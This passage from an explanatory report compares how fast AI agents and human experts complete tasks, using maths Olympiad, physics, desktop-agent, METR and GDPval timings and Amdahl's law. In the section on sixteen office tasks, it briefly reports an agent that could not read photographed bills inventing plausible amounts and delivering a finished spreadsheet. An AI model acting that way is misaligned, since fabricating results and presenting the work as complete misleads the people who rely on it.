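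The averages also imply believable chain lengths. In 16 seconds, Ultrafast can write at most about 12,000 tokens. Cerebras puts its output speed at 11 times that of Fable 5, which would make Fable 5's about 68 tokens per second, or at most 7,700 tokens in 113 seconds. Yet Ultrafast finished the exam only 7 times sooner. One possible explanation is a fixed delay on each question that faster writing doesn't shorten. If both models wrote about 7,300 tokens per question and lost 6.4 seconds to other things, the times would be

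9.7 + 6.4 = 16.1 seconds for Ultrafast

106.6 + 6.4 = 113.0 seconds for Fable 5

The models may also have written different amounts. Cerebras ran them in Codex and Claude Code, the two developers' agent programs, so starting the program or using tools could account for some of the delay.

Cerebras gives no human times for comparison, and no single person could answer all 2,500 questions. To keep up with Ultrafast, a specialist would have to answer a question in 16 seconds, which is long enough to read about 67 words at 250 words a minute. Matching Fable 5 would take an answer in under two minutes. If the averages are right, both models are probably faster than specialists on most of the questions they get right. The totals include time spent on wrong answers, so the time per correct answer is longer. If each model got half the questions right, its time per correct answer would be twice its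 average, or 32 seconds for Ultrafast and 226 seconds for Fable 5.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test of speed because its human contestants have a time limit. School students work on six problems over two sessions of 4.5 hours each.

In 2024, AI was much slower than the contestants. Google DeepMind entered two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said that the systems needed only minutes for one problem but as long as three days for others. A student could spend at most one session on a problem, and three days is 16 times as long, so the speed ratio on the slowest problem was at most about 0.06. Wei estimates that a top human solver needs 100 minutes per problem. By that estimate, AlphaProof's slowest solution took 43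 times as long. People also had to translate the problems into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs, before the systems could start.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of its Gemini model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, within the 4.5-hour limit. The model worked directly from the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI announced the same score under the same conditions. Both models solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, which some students solved, so the models' speed can be compared with the students' only on the first five.

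Finishing within the 4.5-hour limit shows only that the models were no slower than a student who used all the available time. They could have taken ten minutes or four hours. A model writing at 60 tokens per second can produce 972,000 tokens in 4.5 hours, and Gemini could have written more than that in total because, as heise's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics* reports, it considered several possible solutions in parallel. Still, the time taken by the slowest solutions fell from three days to at most 4.5 hours in a single year, a speedup of at least 16 times if the 2024 systems used the full three days.

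In July 2026, AI systems got perfect scores on the problems from a maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported this result for the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu). *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reported that Huawei's system also got a perfect score, as did only 7 of the 666 human contestants. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline, but InternetUA doesn't report how long they had. According to the same article, an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and all four got full marks. These results show that AI can now solve every problem in the contest, but not how quickly.

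### Physics problems that take an expert a day

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists and estimated that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. These are the hardest questions with both estimates of human time and token counts. The models worked as agents that could run programs and, in the main test, search the web, so their output is not a single reasoning chain, but the token counts still show how much a current model writes to solve a problem this hard.

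Chandra and colleagues give only a time limit, 8 hours per problem or 20 hours for one group of linked problems, and no running times. The writing times below assume 60 tokens per second for every model.

| Model | Problems solved, of 50 | Average output tokens per problem | Writing time at 60 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 18,400 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 143,000 | 40 minutes |
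| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 115,000 | 32 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 460,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 194,000 | 54 minutes |

All five averages are well below 1.7 million tokens, the break-even length for an eight-hour day. Astra, the most successful model, also wrote the least. Its longest solution took 62,000 tokens, or about 17 minutes of writing, and half of its solutions took fewer than 14,000 tokens. Its actual output speed of around 50 tokens per second would raise its average writing time from 5 minutes to 6.

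For one of the problems, there is a human time to set beside Astra's token count. It asks for the Page time of a black string, a relative of a black hole, in a particular set-up. A co-author of an earlier paper on a similar problem took about a day to adapt the old calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts able to solve it without AI would have needed several days. Astra solved it with 13,000 tokens:

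13,000 / 60 = 217 seconds, or less than 4 minutes

That would make Astra about 130 times as fast as the physicist, assuming an eight-hour workday. This is an upper estimate because it counts only the time spent writing. The lower limit is more certain because Astra must have finished within the 8 hours allowed. It was therefore at least as fast as the physicist, who also had the advantage of starting from familiar work.

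DeepSeek's model wrote 3.9 million tokens on the same problem, 300 times as many as Astra, and got it wrong. That would have taken 18 hours at 60 tokens per second, but the limit was 8 hours, so the model must have averaged at least 137 tokens per second if it wrote in a single stream. Failed attempts often run longer than successful ones, so an average that includes them can make a model look slower than it is when it succeeds.

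A single response also has a maximum length, and a model that reaches it stops without an answer. On a problem in quantum field theory, Opus reached its output limit repeatedly and wrote 640,000 tokens in all without giving a valid answer. If it reached the limit at least twice, the limit is at most 320,000 tokens, which take an hour and a half to write at 60 tokens per second. A single response from such a model therefore can't take longer than an expert's working day.

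These figures suggest that AI's speed advantage is larger on harder tasks, whereas one participant in the LessWrong discussion about thinking speed expected AI to lose its advantage on those tasks first. Reasoning models from 2025 were about as fast as people at judgements that took 15 seconds, while Astra's writing time on the physics problems was a small fraction of an expert's day. The comparison is imperfect, since Astra is a newer model and had tools. But much of an expert's day goes to finding papers, recalling methods and doing algebra by hand. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, and Chandra and colleagues suggest that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

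Writing time is a poor guide to total time when a problem needs a lot of computing. The expected solution to one problem, about air or water flowing over a flat plate, is a three-dimensional simulation of the flow. Astra wrote only 7,000 tokens for it, which takes about two minutes. If it ran a full simulation on the test machine, which had two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, that probably took much longer.

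## How agent steps and tools add up

Output speed determines only part of the time an agent takes, because the agent writes in short bursts and waits for a tool after most of them. On long tasks, a few slow tool calls can take more time than all the writing.

### One step from start to finish

*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, reports detailed timings of single steps from about 4,300 logged sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex in their daily research work.

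A step begins when the previous tool returns its result. The agent program adds the result to the history, which holds the user's request and all model and tool output since then, and sends the full history to the provider. The model reads it, reasons briefly and writes a request for the next tool. The program may ask the user for permission before running that tool. The step ends when the tool finishes.

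In the median step, the model received about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. The median step took 4.9 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time. The averages were much higher, at 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time. Some tool calls run for minutes or hours, which raises the tool average.

### Reading a growing history

The history gets longer with every step. If each step adds *a* tokens and the model has to process the whole history from the beginning each time, it reads a total of

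$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over *n* steps. For 40 steps of 1,800 tokens each, which is close to the average growth that Zhu and colleagues measured, this comes to 1.48 million tokens. Providers avoid most of this work by keeping the KV cache from one step to the next, so that the model has to process only the new tokens. The total then falls to 40 × 1,800 = 72,000 tokens, about a twentieth as many. In the developers' logs, 95.7% of all input tokens came from the cache.

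Even with caching, a long history still slows the model down. As the input to Codex grew from about 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, the median delay before the first token rose from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds, and the output speed fell from 74 to 55 tokens per second. For a typical Codex output of 184 tokens, that means

1.5 + 184/74 = 4.0 seconds with the short history

2.9 + 184/55 = 6.2 seconds with the long one

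The history is 15 times as long, but the step takes only about 1.6 times as long.

Providers delete caches that nobody has used for a while. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from the first week of June 2026. When users replied within two minutes, at least 95% of the next model call's input was typically still in the cache. After more than ten minutes, almost none of it was, and the model had to process the history again.

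A history can also outgrow the model's context limit. The agent then has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, a step developers call compaction. The median compaction took 22% of the time the agent spent on the user's request and made most of the old cache useless. Only 7.8% of sessions included a compaction, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens, so this delay mainly affects the longest tasks.

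### Desktop agents in 2025

Long histories slowed the desktop agents of 2025 much more. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two of them, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a set of 369 jobs in ordinary desktop programs. These agents look at a screenshot, click or type something, and look again. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person with basic computer skills can do in under 30 seconds. That is a speed ratio of about 0.04. Agent S2 needed over 40 minutes and 50 steps to create a user account with access to a single folder, and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

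Nearly all of this time went to model calls. Agent S2 spent 53% of its time calling a large model to plan each step and 34% calling it again to reflect on the result. In GTA1, a model drafted several plans at once, which took 75% of the time, and then chose one, which took 23%. Taking screenshots and carrying out the actions took only 3% of the time for Agent S2 and 1% for GTA1. Late steps took up to three times as long as early ones because each prompt included the screenshots and notes from all earlier steps.

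Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out a short sequence of actions for every OSWorld task and concluded that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. They got these figures by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by an efficiency score. A success adds less to the score if it took extra steps, and steps wasted on failed tasks also lower the score. The score was 15.6% when every action counted as a step, and 9.6% when actions that a person could choose from the same screenshot counted as one. The two ratios therefore don't directly measure the extra steps in successful runs.

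### Desktop agents in 2026

A year later, agents completed the same kind of task in a minute or two. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of agent set-ups on 50 OSWorld tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to reason only a little, scored 90.8% and averaged 89.5 seconds per task. People take a median of about two minutes per task on the full OSWorld set.

Much of the improvement comes from doing more in each step. Astra took only 5.9 steps per task because it requested about three actions at a time, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. At a higher reasoning setting, it took 127 seconds per task, compared with 183 seconds when Aggarwal and colleagues allowed it only one action per step. Its score was the same either way.

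Astra spent only about a third of its time writing in the 89.5-second runs. It wrote 1,579 tokens per task, which takes 29 seconds at 54 tokens per second. The desktop took another 13 seconds to carry out the actions and return screenshots. The remaining 47 seconds or so presumably went to queueing, reading and the agent program itself.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks in June. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using evidence from emails, a bank website and an earlier report. A skilled person needs a median of 1.6 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 steps on the original OSWorld. The test program paused for 3 seconds after each action, so the pauses alone took

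318 × 3 seconds = 954 seconds, or about 16 minutes

The best agent in the June paper completed 20.6% of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a later leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%.

Aggarwal and colleagues also timed Astra on 52 of these longer tasks. At high reasoning effort, it averaged 914 seconds (about 15 minutes) per task and earned 75% of the available points. The longer tasks took eight times as many steps as the original ones, but at the same effort the average step was only 15% slower (17.8 seconds, up from 15.5), so the growing history no longer had much effect on speed. Steel's leaderboard lists a longer time, roughly 40 minutes per task, for a test from Astra's launch that simulated delays. Both times are well below 1.6 hours, but they include tasks that Astra left partly undone, so they don't give a valid speed ratio.

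### Model time and tool time

Two large studies of coding agents give seemingly conflicting figures for how much time goes to the model and how much to tools. In the Copilot data, model calls took 85.4% of the time and tools 4.7%. These shares must leave out most of the time when users were idle, which made up 80% of the median session with more than one request. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, tools took 59.8% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer, and the model took 41.0%. These shares total slightly more than 100% because some tools run while the model is writing. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, reports 61.0% for tools and 37.7% for the model in a larger set of logs.

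The difference between a typical request and an average one explains much of the disagreement.

| Time per request (Zhu and colleagues) | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| Model | 29 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| Tools | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

In a typical request, the agent reads and edits a few files, which takes almost no time. A few requests involve long builds, tests or experiments, and these raise the average. About 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of all tool time.

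Copilot's averages show the same pattern. Its median tool call took 0.17 seconds and its average one 16.7 seconds. With an average of 7.6 tool calls per request, that makes

7.6 × 16.7 = 127 seconds of tool time

out of an average of 396 seconds per request, or about a third. The 4.7% presumably describes ordinary sessions better than the total time that Copilot users spend waiting. For hard tasks, which are more likely to need long tests or experiments, the averages are probably the better guide.

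Agents that do research on the web also wait for tools. Loading a heavy web page or waiting for a server often takes several seconds, according to a rough estimate in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

### What faster writing can gain

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. Suppose that writing takes a share *p* of an agent's time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − *p*) for the other work plus *p*/*s* for the writing. The whole task therefore becomes faster by a factor of

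$$G = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

However large *s* becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), because the other work still takes the same time.

In the running example, writing takes 18 of the 30 seconds in each step, or 60%. If writing became 14 times faster, the 40 steps would take 8.9 minutes instead of 20, a 2.3-fold speedup. Even with instant writing, they would take 8 minutes, a 2.5-fold speedup. The version with longer reasoning spends 78 seconds of each 90-second step writing, so it would gain more from writing 14 times faster, with its total time falling from 60 minutes to under 12.

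Cerebras measured such a gain in July 2026 on GDPval, a set of knowledge-work tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed them 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than at standard speed. If its output speed was the full 14 times higher, Amdahl's law gives the share of the original time that went to writing:

$$p = \frac{1 - 1/G}{1 - 1/s} = \frac{1 - 1/5.6}{1 - 1/14} \approx 0.88$$

The other 12% would limit the gain from any output speed to about 8.7.

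But 14 is a maximum. If the actual factor was lower, writing must have taken a larger share of the original time to produce the same 5.6-fold gain, and faster output could still bring a larger further gain.

| Actual increase in output speed | Share of original time spent writing | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 |
| 10 times | 91% | 11.5 |
| 8 times | 94% | 16 |
| 7 times | 96% | 24 |
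| 5.6 times | 100% | no limit |

The calculation assumes that the model wrote the same amount in both modes and that only its writing became faster. If the Cerebras chips also reduced queueing or input-processing time, the 88% would include some of that time.

The same formula gives very different results for other kinds of work. The table below counts all model time in the two sets of coding sessions as writing, which overstates the gains.

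| Work | Share of time sped up | Gain from 14 times faster output | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, if the factor was 14 | 88% | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Copilot sessions | 85% | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Running example | 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Developers' logs (Zhu and colleagues) | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Astra on OSWorld 2.0 tasks | 29% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The figure for Astra assumes an output speed of 54 tokens per second. At that speed, generating its 14,146 tokens per task takes 262 of the 914 seconds. Faster output would therefore save little time for a desktop agent that writes as few tokens as Astra. It would help most with tasks that need long reasoning and few calls to slow tools.

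### Waits that a faster model cannot shorten

Some tools take the same time whoever starts them. A training run that needs six hours of computing still needs six hours if the agent sets it up in a minute, and a bacterial culture grows no faster for an AI than for a biologist. These waits reduce the agent's lead because the expert has them too. Suppose the task in the running example also needs a one-hour experiment. The expert's elapsed time rises from 2 hours to 3, and the agent's from 20 minutes to 80:

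180 / 80 = 2.25

The agent was six times as fast as the expert before and is now just over twice as fast. If it makes mistakes and has to run the experiment three times, it needs 200 minutes and finishes after an expert who gets it right the first time.

Agents also wait for people. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the developers of 86 agents in regular or trial use in 2025. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median wait for a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 20.6 minutes. If the agent in the running example had to stop for a person after every ten steps, it would wait three times before finishing its 40 steps:

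20 + 3 × 1.4 = 24 minutes with typical replies

20 + 3 × 20.6 = 82 minutes with slow ones

The speed ratio would fall from 6 to 5 in one case and to 1.5 in the other. Permission requests probably also add some waiting inside a step. For Codex, 18.6% of the time between a tool request and its result was not spent running the tool, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause the longest of these gaps.

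### Waits that an agent can avoid

An agent can save more time by taking fewer steps than by taking each step faster. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the OSWorld tasks at two reasoning settings. At the low setting, the agent wrote 1,598 tokens per task but made 56 model calls, often to repeat an action that had already failed, and took 492 seconds. At the medium setting, it wrote 4,125 tokens, made 32.5 calls and took 268 seconds, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. Each call took between 8 and 9 seconds at both settings, so the extra reasoning saved time by reducing the number of calls.

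More reasoning doesn't always help, though. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both the low and medium settings, but took 127 seconds at low and 250 seconds at medium. It already did well with little reasoning, so it had few failed actions to avoid.

Removing fixed pauses doesn't always make an agent faster. Desktop agents usually wait a couple of seconds after each action to let the program respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that returned a screenshot within 30 milliseconds. It cut the desktop's processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but Astra's total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Some screenshots now arrived before the program had responded. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another one 5.8 seconds later.

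Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, kept the pause but made its length depend on the screen. A small model monitors the screen and resumes the agent as soon as the screen stops changing. It also interrupts the agent if the screen changes during reasoning. On 100 OSWorld tasks, this cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by 33%, with about the same success rate.

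Agents can also start several tools at once when none depends on another's result. Copilot does this in 7% of cases, usually with two or three file reads or searches. This saves little time because those tools finish quickly. Builds and terminal commands take far longer, but agents rarely run them in parallel because one may change files that another depends on.

Extra reasoning is most useful just before a slow tool call. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* estimates that a model takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to reflect and compare several options. If that stops the agent from following a useless search plan with five page loads of several seconds each, it saves far more time than it takes. Avoiding a useless hour-long experiment would save even more.

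## Measured times of agents and experts on the same tasks

Researchers can time an agent's run exactly, but the human time for the same task is less certain because it depends on who does the work, how well they know the project and which attempts the researchers count. Published speed ratios differ partly because studies make these choices differently.

### How METR times people

METR pays people to attempt the same software tasks as the AI agents it tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the first results, which used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a set of tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and then write a program that does it.

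The people who attempted these longer tasks were contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. But they had never seen the tasks before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

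Newcomers spend time on things that an expert in the middle of their own work can skip. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. The human times are therefore longer than an established expert would need, which raises the speed ratio.

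Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. From about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286, discarding failures and attempts with other problems, such as forbidden use of AI tools. On the longest tasks, often more than half of the contractors failed. Those who succeed are likely to be the quicker ones, so the human time comes out too short and the speed ratio too low. The researchers excluded failures because many contractors seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, and because the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

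The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. To get it for two attempts, one multiplies the times and takes the square root. If one contractor needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Against the agent in the running example, which takes 20 minutes, that makes a difference:

120 / 20 = 6 with the geometric mean

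150 / 20 = 7.5 with the ordinary average

The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so using it also lowers the speed ratio. Kwa and colleagues preferred it because it better predicts whether a model will succeed at a task.

Kwa and colleagues had no suitable timing for 21 of the 169 tasks, so they estimated the human time. Such estimates can be too long or too short. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software repairs, they found that the published estimates for the easiest repairs were shorter than the times their contractors needed. Those estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the program. They counted all seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, as eight hours long because that was the time limit.

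### What changes if the expert knows the project

Kwa and colleagues also measured how much faster people are when they know the project. They gave several real problems from one of their own code repositories to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. Four of the problems have times for both groups.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's time relative to maintainer's |
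|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 times |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 times |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 times |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 times |

The contractor's solution to problem 8 still needed changes before the maintainers could use it, so the true gap there is probably larger.

An agent can easily be faster than the contractor and slower than the maintainer. Suppose the two hours in the running example are a contractor's time, and a maintainer is between 5 and 18 times as fast. The maintainer then needs between 24 and just under 7 minutes, while the agent still needs 20:

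24 / 20 = 1.2

6.7 / 20 = 0.3

The speed ratio falls from 6 to between 0.3 and 1.2. The drop would be smaller on most of METR's tasks, because the designers chose tasks that need little background knowledge. But a lot of professional work needs such knowledge, and companies usually give that work to people who already have it.

Background knowledge also affects whether an agent succeeds. Adding simple comments to ten program files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the three models that Kwa and colleagues tested, all from 2024, never fully completed the task in about 30 attempts. The contractors' times predicted the models' success much better than the maintainers' times did. The models knew the tools that confused the contractors but had trouble with the wider context of the project.

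### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon of two hours is easy to misread as meaning that the agent works for two hours. It actually means that the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person two hours. Kwa and colleagues calculate it by fitting this formula to an agent's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. When the task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might take five minutes or five hours to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

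The same calculation gives the human contractors a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although they could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up, but it shows that a horizon can be far from the time someone spends working.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, mainly because they became more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. These improvements could double a model's horizon without changing its speed ratio. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but according to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results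 on the rest. The horizon for an 80% chance of success is four to six times shorter than the horizon for a 50% chance.

METR counts a task as long only if it is one coherent piece of work. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because different people or agents could solve them at the same time.

### Software tasks that agents complete

METR has these human times and runs agents on the same tasks, but it doesn't publish exact times for the agents. It says they vary greatly depending on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up. This is a real difficulty, since OpenAI alone offers one model at two output speeds that differ by up to a factor of 14. But without the agents' times, nobody outside METR can work out how the ratio of agent speed to human speed changes with the length of the task.

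METR found that agents are generally several times faster than people, and attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a whole program in one go, while a person would write part of it, test it and continue. Agents also need to look up fewer things. In addition, many agents write code much faster than people do.

The recordings of the contractors give a rough idea of how much the looking up matters. If a contractor spends a quarter of a two-hour task on it and an agent skips it entirely, the remaining work takes 90 minutes at human speed:

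120 / 90 = 1.33

Even if looking things up takes somewhat more than a quarter of the time, skipping it explains only a small part of a several-fold speed advantage. The rest must come from faster writing and fewer rounds of writing and testing.

The finding covers only tasks that agents complete. It includes relatively few long tasks, because agents fail at those more often, and it excludes the time agents spend on failed attempts.

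### Sixteen office tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on work outside software as well. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records, predicting stock prices or designing a company's landing page. For each task, they hired three freelancers with relevant professional experience and recorded their screens and their mouse and keyboard activity. Four agents did the same tasks: two commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent program, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

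On the tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time:

1 / (1 − 0.883) = 8.5

Including failed work hardly changed the result. The agents still took 88.6% less time than the freelancers, a ratio of 8.8. But their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. In one case, an agent that could not read the amounts on photographed bills saved time by skipping this hard part of the task, making up plausible numbers and delivering a finished spreadsheet.

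The agents also took 96.4% fewer actions on the tasks that both sides completed. This seems to support METR's explanation, but Wang and colleagues recorded human actions in much smaller pieces. Typing a short phrase counted as one action for a person, while an agent could write an entire file in one action. Even after the researchers had merged repeated keystrokes and scrolling, the average human recording contained 981 actions, compared with 34 for an agent. Dividing the remaining share of time by the remaining share of actions gives the relative length of an action:

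0.117 / 0.036 = 3.3

Each agent action therefore took about 3.3 times as long as a human one, which is unsurprising if each agent action contained far more work. The 96.4% figure partly reflects this difference in recording, so it doesn't measure how much time the agents saved by doing less.

The way the agents worked is better evidence. They wrote programs for nearly everything, even slides and logos, while people switched between applications such as Excel, PowerPoint and Figma. Cleaning thousands of rows of data takes much longer by hand than with a program.

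Some of the extra human time went into better work. Two of the three freelancers who designed a landing page made it adapt to phones and tablets, while every agent made a version for laptops only. People also took more care over formatting. A speed ratio that counts both results as successes doesn't account for this difference in quality. Freelancers used AI tools in about a quarter of their recordings, so some of the human times include help from AI.

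In one data analysis task, the Manus agent working alone got stuck looking for the right files and failed. A person then found the files and let the agent do the analysis. Together they took 68.7% less time than a person working alone, a speed ratio of 3.2.

### OpenAI's figures for GDPval

The largest published ratios come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's set of knowledge-work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, such as preparing a presentation or a spreadsheet. They reported how long each task takes in practice, and others in the same occupation checked the figures. Unlike METR's contractors, the professionals already knew the work, but nobody timed them.

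For the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues put the average human time at 404 minutes and divided it by each model's average response time. The response times below come from dividing 404 minutes by their ratios.

| Model | Outputs that experts preferred to the human work | Average response time | Human time divided by response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 minutes | 327 |
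| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 minutes | 186 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 minutes | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 minutes | 90 |

GPT-4o had the highest ratio, at 327 times the experts' speed, but it produced the worst work. The experts preferred its output only one time in eight. These figures support the claim that models deliver a first draft very quickly, but they are not strict speed ratios, because most of the outputs were worse than the human work.

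In its announcement, OpenAI rounded the result to 100 times faster than experts. As Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out, the figure counts only the model's running time. It leaves out the time experts spend checking the output, an average of 109 minutes, and redoing the task when the output isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues included both and calculated that using GPT-5 would make an expert only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast.

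The figure also leaves out the time it takes to explain the task. GDPval's instructions contain all the background a model needs, and someone had to write that down. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't add review time to the human side, although companies often check their employees' work too.

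Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a much lower ratio, with GPT-5.2 Thinking doing the tasks at more than 11 times the speed of experts. Human judges rated its work as good as or better than the experts' in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. If the human average was still 404 minutes, the model took up to 37 minutes per task, about eight times as long as GPT-5. OpenAI says only that the estimate uses "historical metrics", so it may have measured the two models differently. The change still fits the pattern among the older models, where better work took longer.

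### The same tasks timed in 2026

The most complete timings of this kind are in *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, October 2026), which timed five freely downloadable models working as agents on the 220 public GDPval tasks. The times run until the agent stopped, so they include tool use, set-up and failed runs. The averages ranged from 7.7 minutes for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 51 minutes for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced the most valuable work and averaged 22.7 minutes.

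Zeinali and colleagues also report expert and AI times for just the tasks where a judge rated GLM 5.2's work at least as good as the expert's. The table shows seven of their 13 occupation groups.

| Occupations | Expert time | AI time | Speed ratio | Share of tasks won or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production supervisors | 9.0 hours | 38 minutes | 14 | 40% |
| Engineering | 6.1 hours | 27 minutes | 14 | 69% |
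| Software development | 3.7 hours | 26 minutes | 9 | 80% |
| Management | 3.4 hours | 18 minutes | 11 | 79% |
| Healthcare | 3.0 hours | 25 minutes | 7 | 28% |
| Sales | 1.6 hours | 20 minutes | 5 | 55% |
| Law | 1.3 hours | 23 minutes | 3 | 60% |

Across all 13 groups, the experts took an average of about 3.2 hours and GLM 5.2 took about 22 minutes. These averages use the researchers' weights, which reflect each sector's share of the economy. GLM 5.2 was about 9 times as fast as the experts on the 58% of tasks (also weighted) where its work was good enough.

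The experts' times vary much more between task groups than the agent's do. Production tasks took the experts seven times as long as legal ones, but took GLM 5.2 only 1.7 times as long. The agent's advantage is largest on the tasks that take people longest, as it also seemed to be in the physics problems and content moderation tests. The individual rows are less reliable than this overall pattern. For example, the ratio of 14 for production tasks comes from only two of the five tasks, the ones GLM 5.2 did well enough.

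Patwardhan and colleagues found that models from 2025 did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Agents were therefore most likely to fail on the tasks where they could save the most time.

Many professionals now use AI themselves, and Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with them too. Experts who used Claude through a chat window took about 23% less time than unaided experts, although the error range includes no saving at all. GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often as it matched the work of unaided experts. Where it did, it took 83.7% less time:

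1 / (1 − 0.837) = 6.1

On the same tasks, the agent's speed ratio against unaided experts was 7.9. Experts' use of AI therefore narrowed the agent's lead in speed only slightly, but made it much harder for the agent to match the quality of their work.

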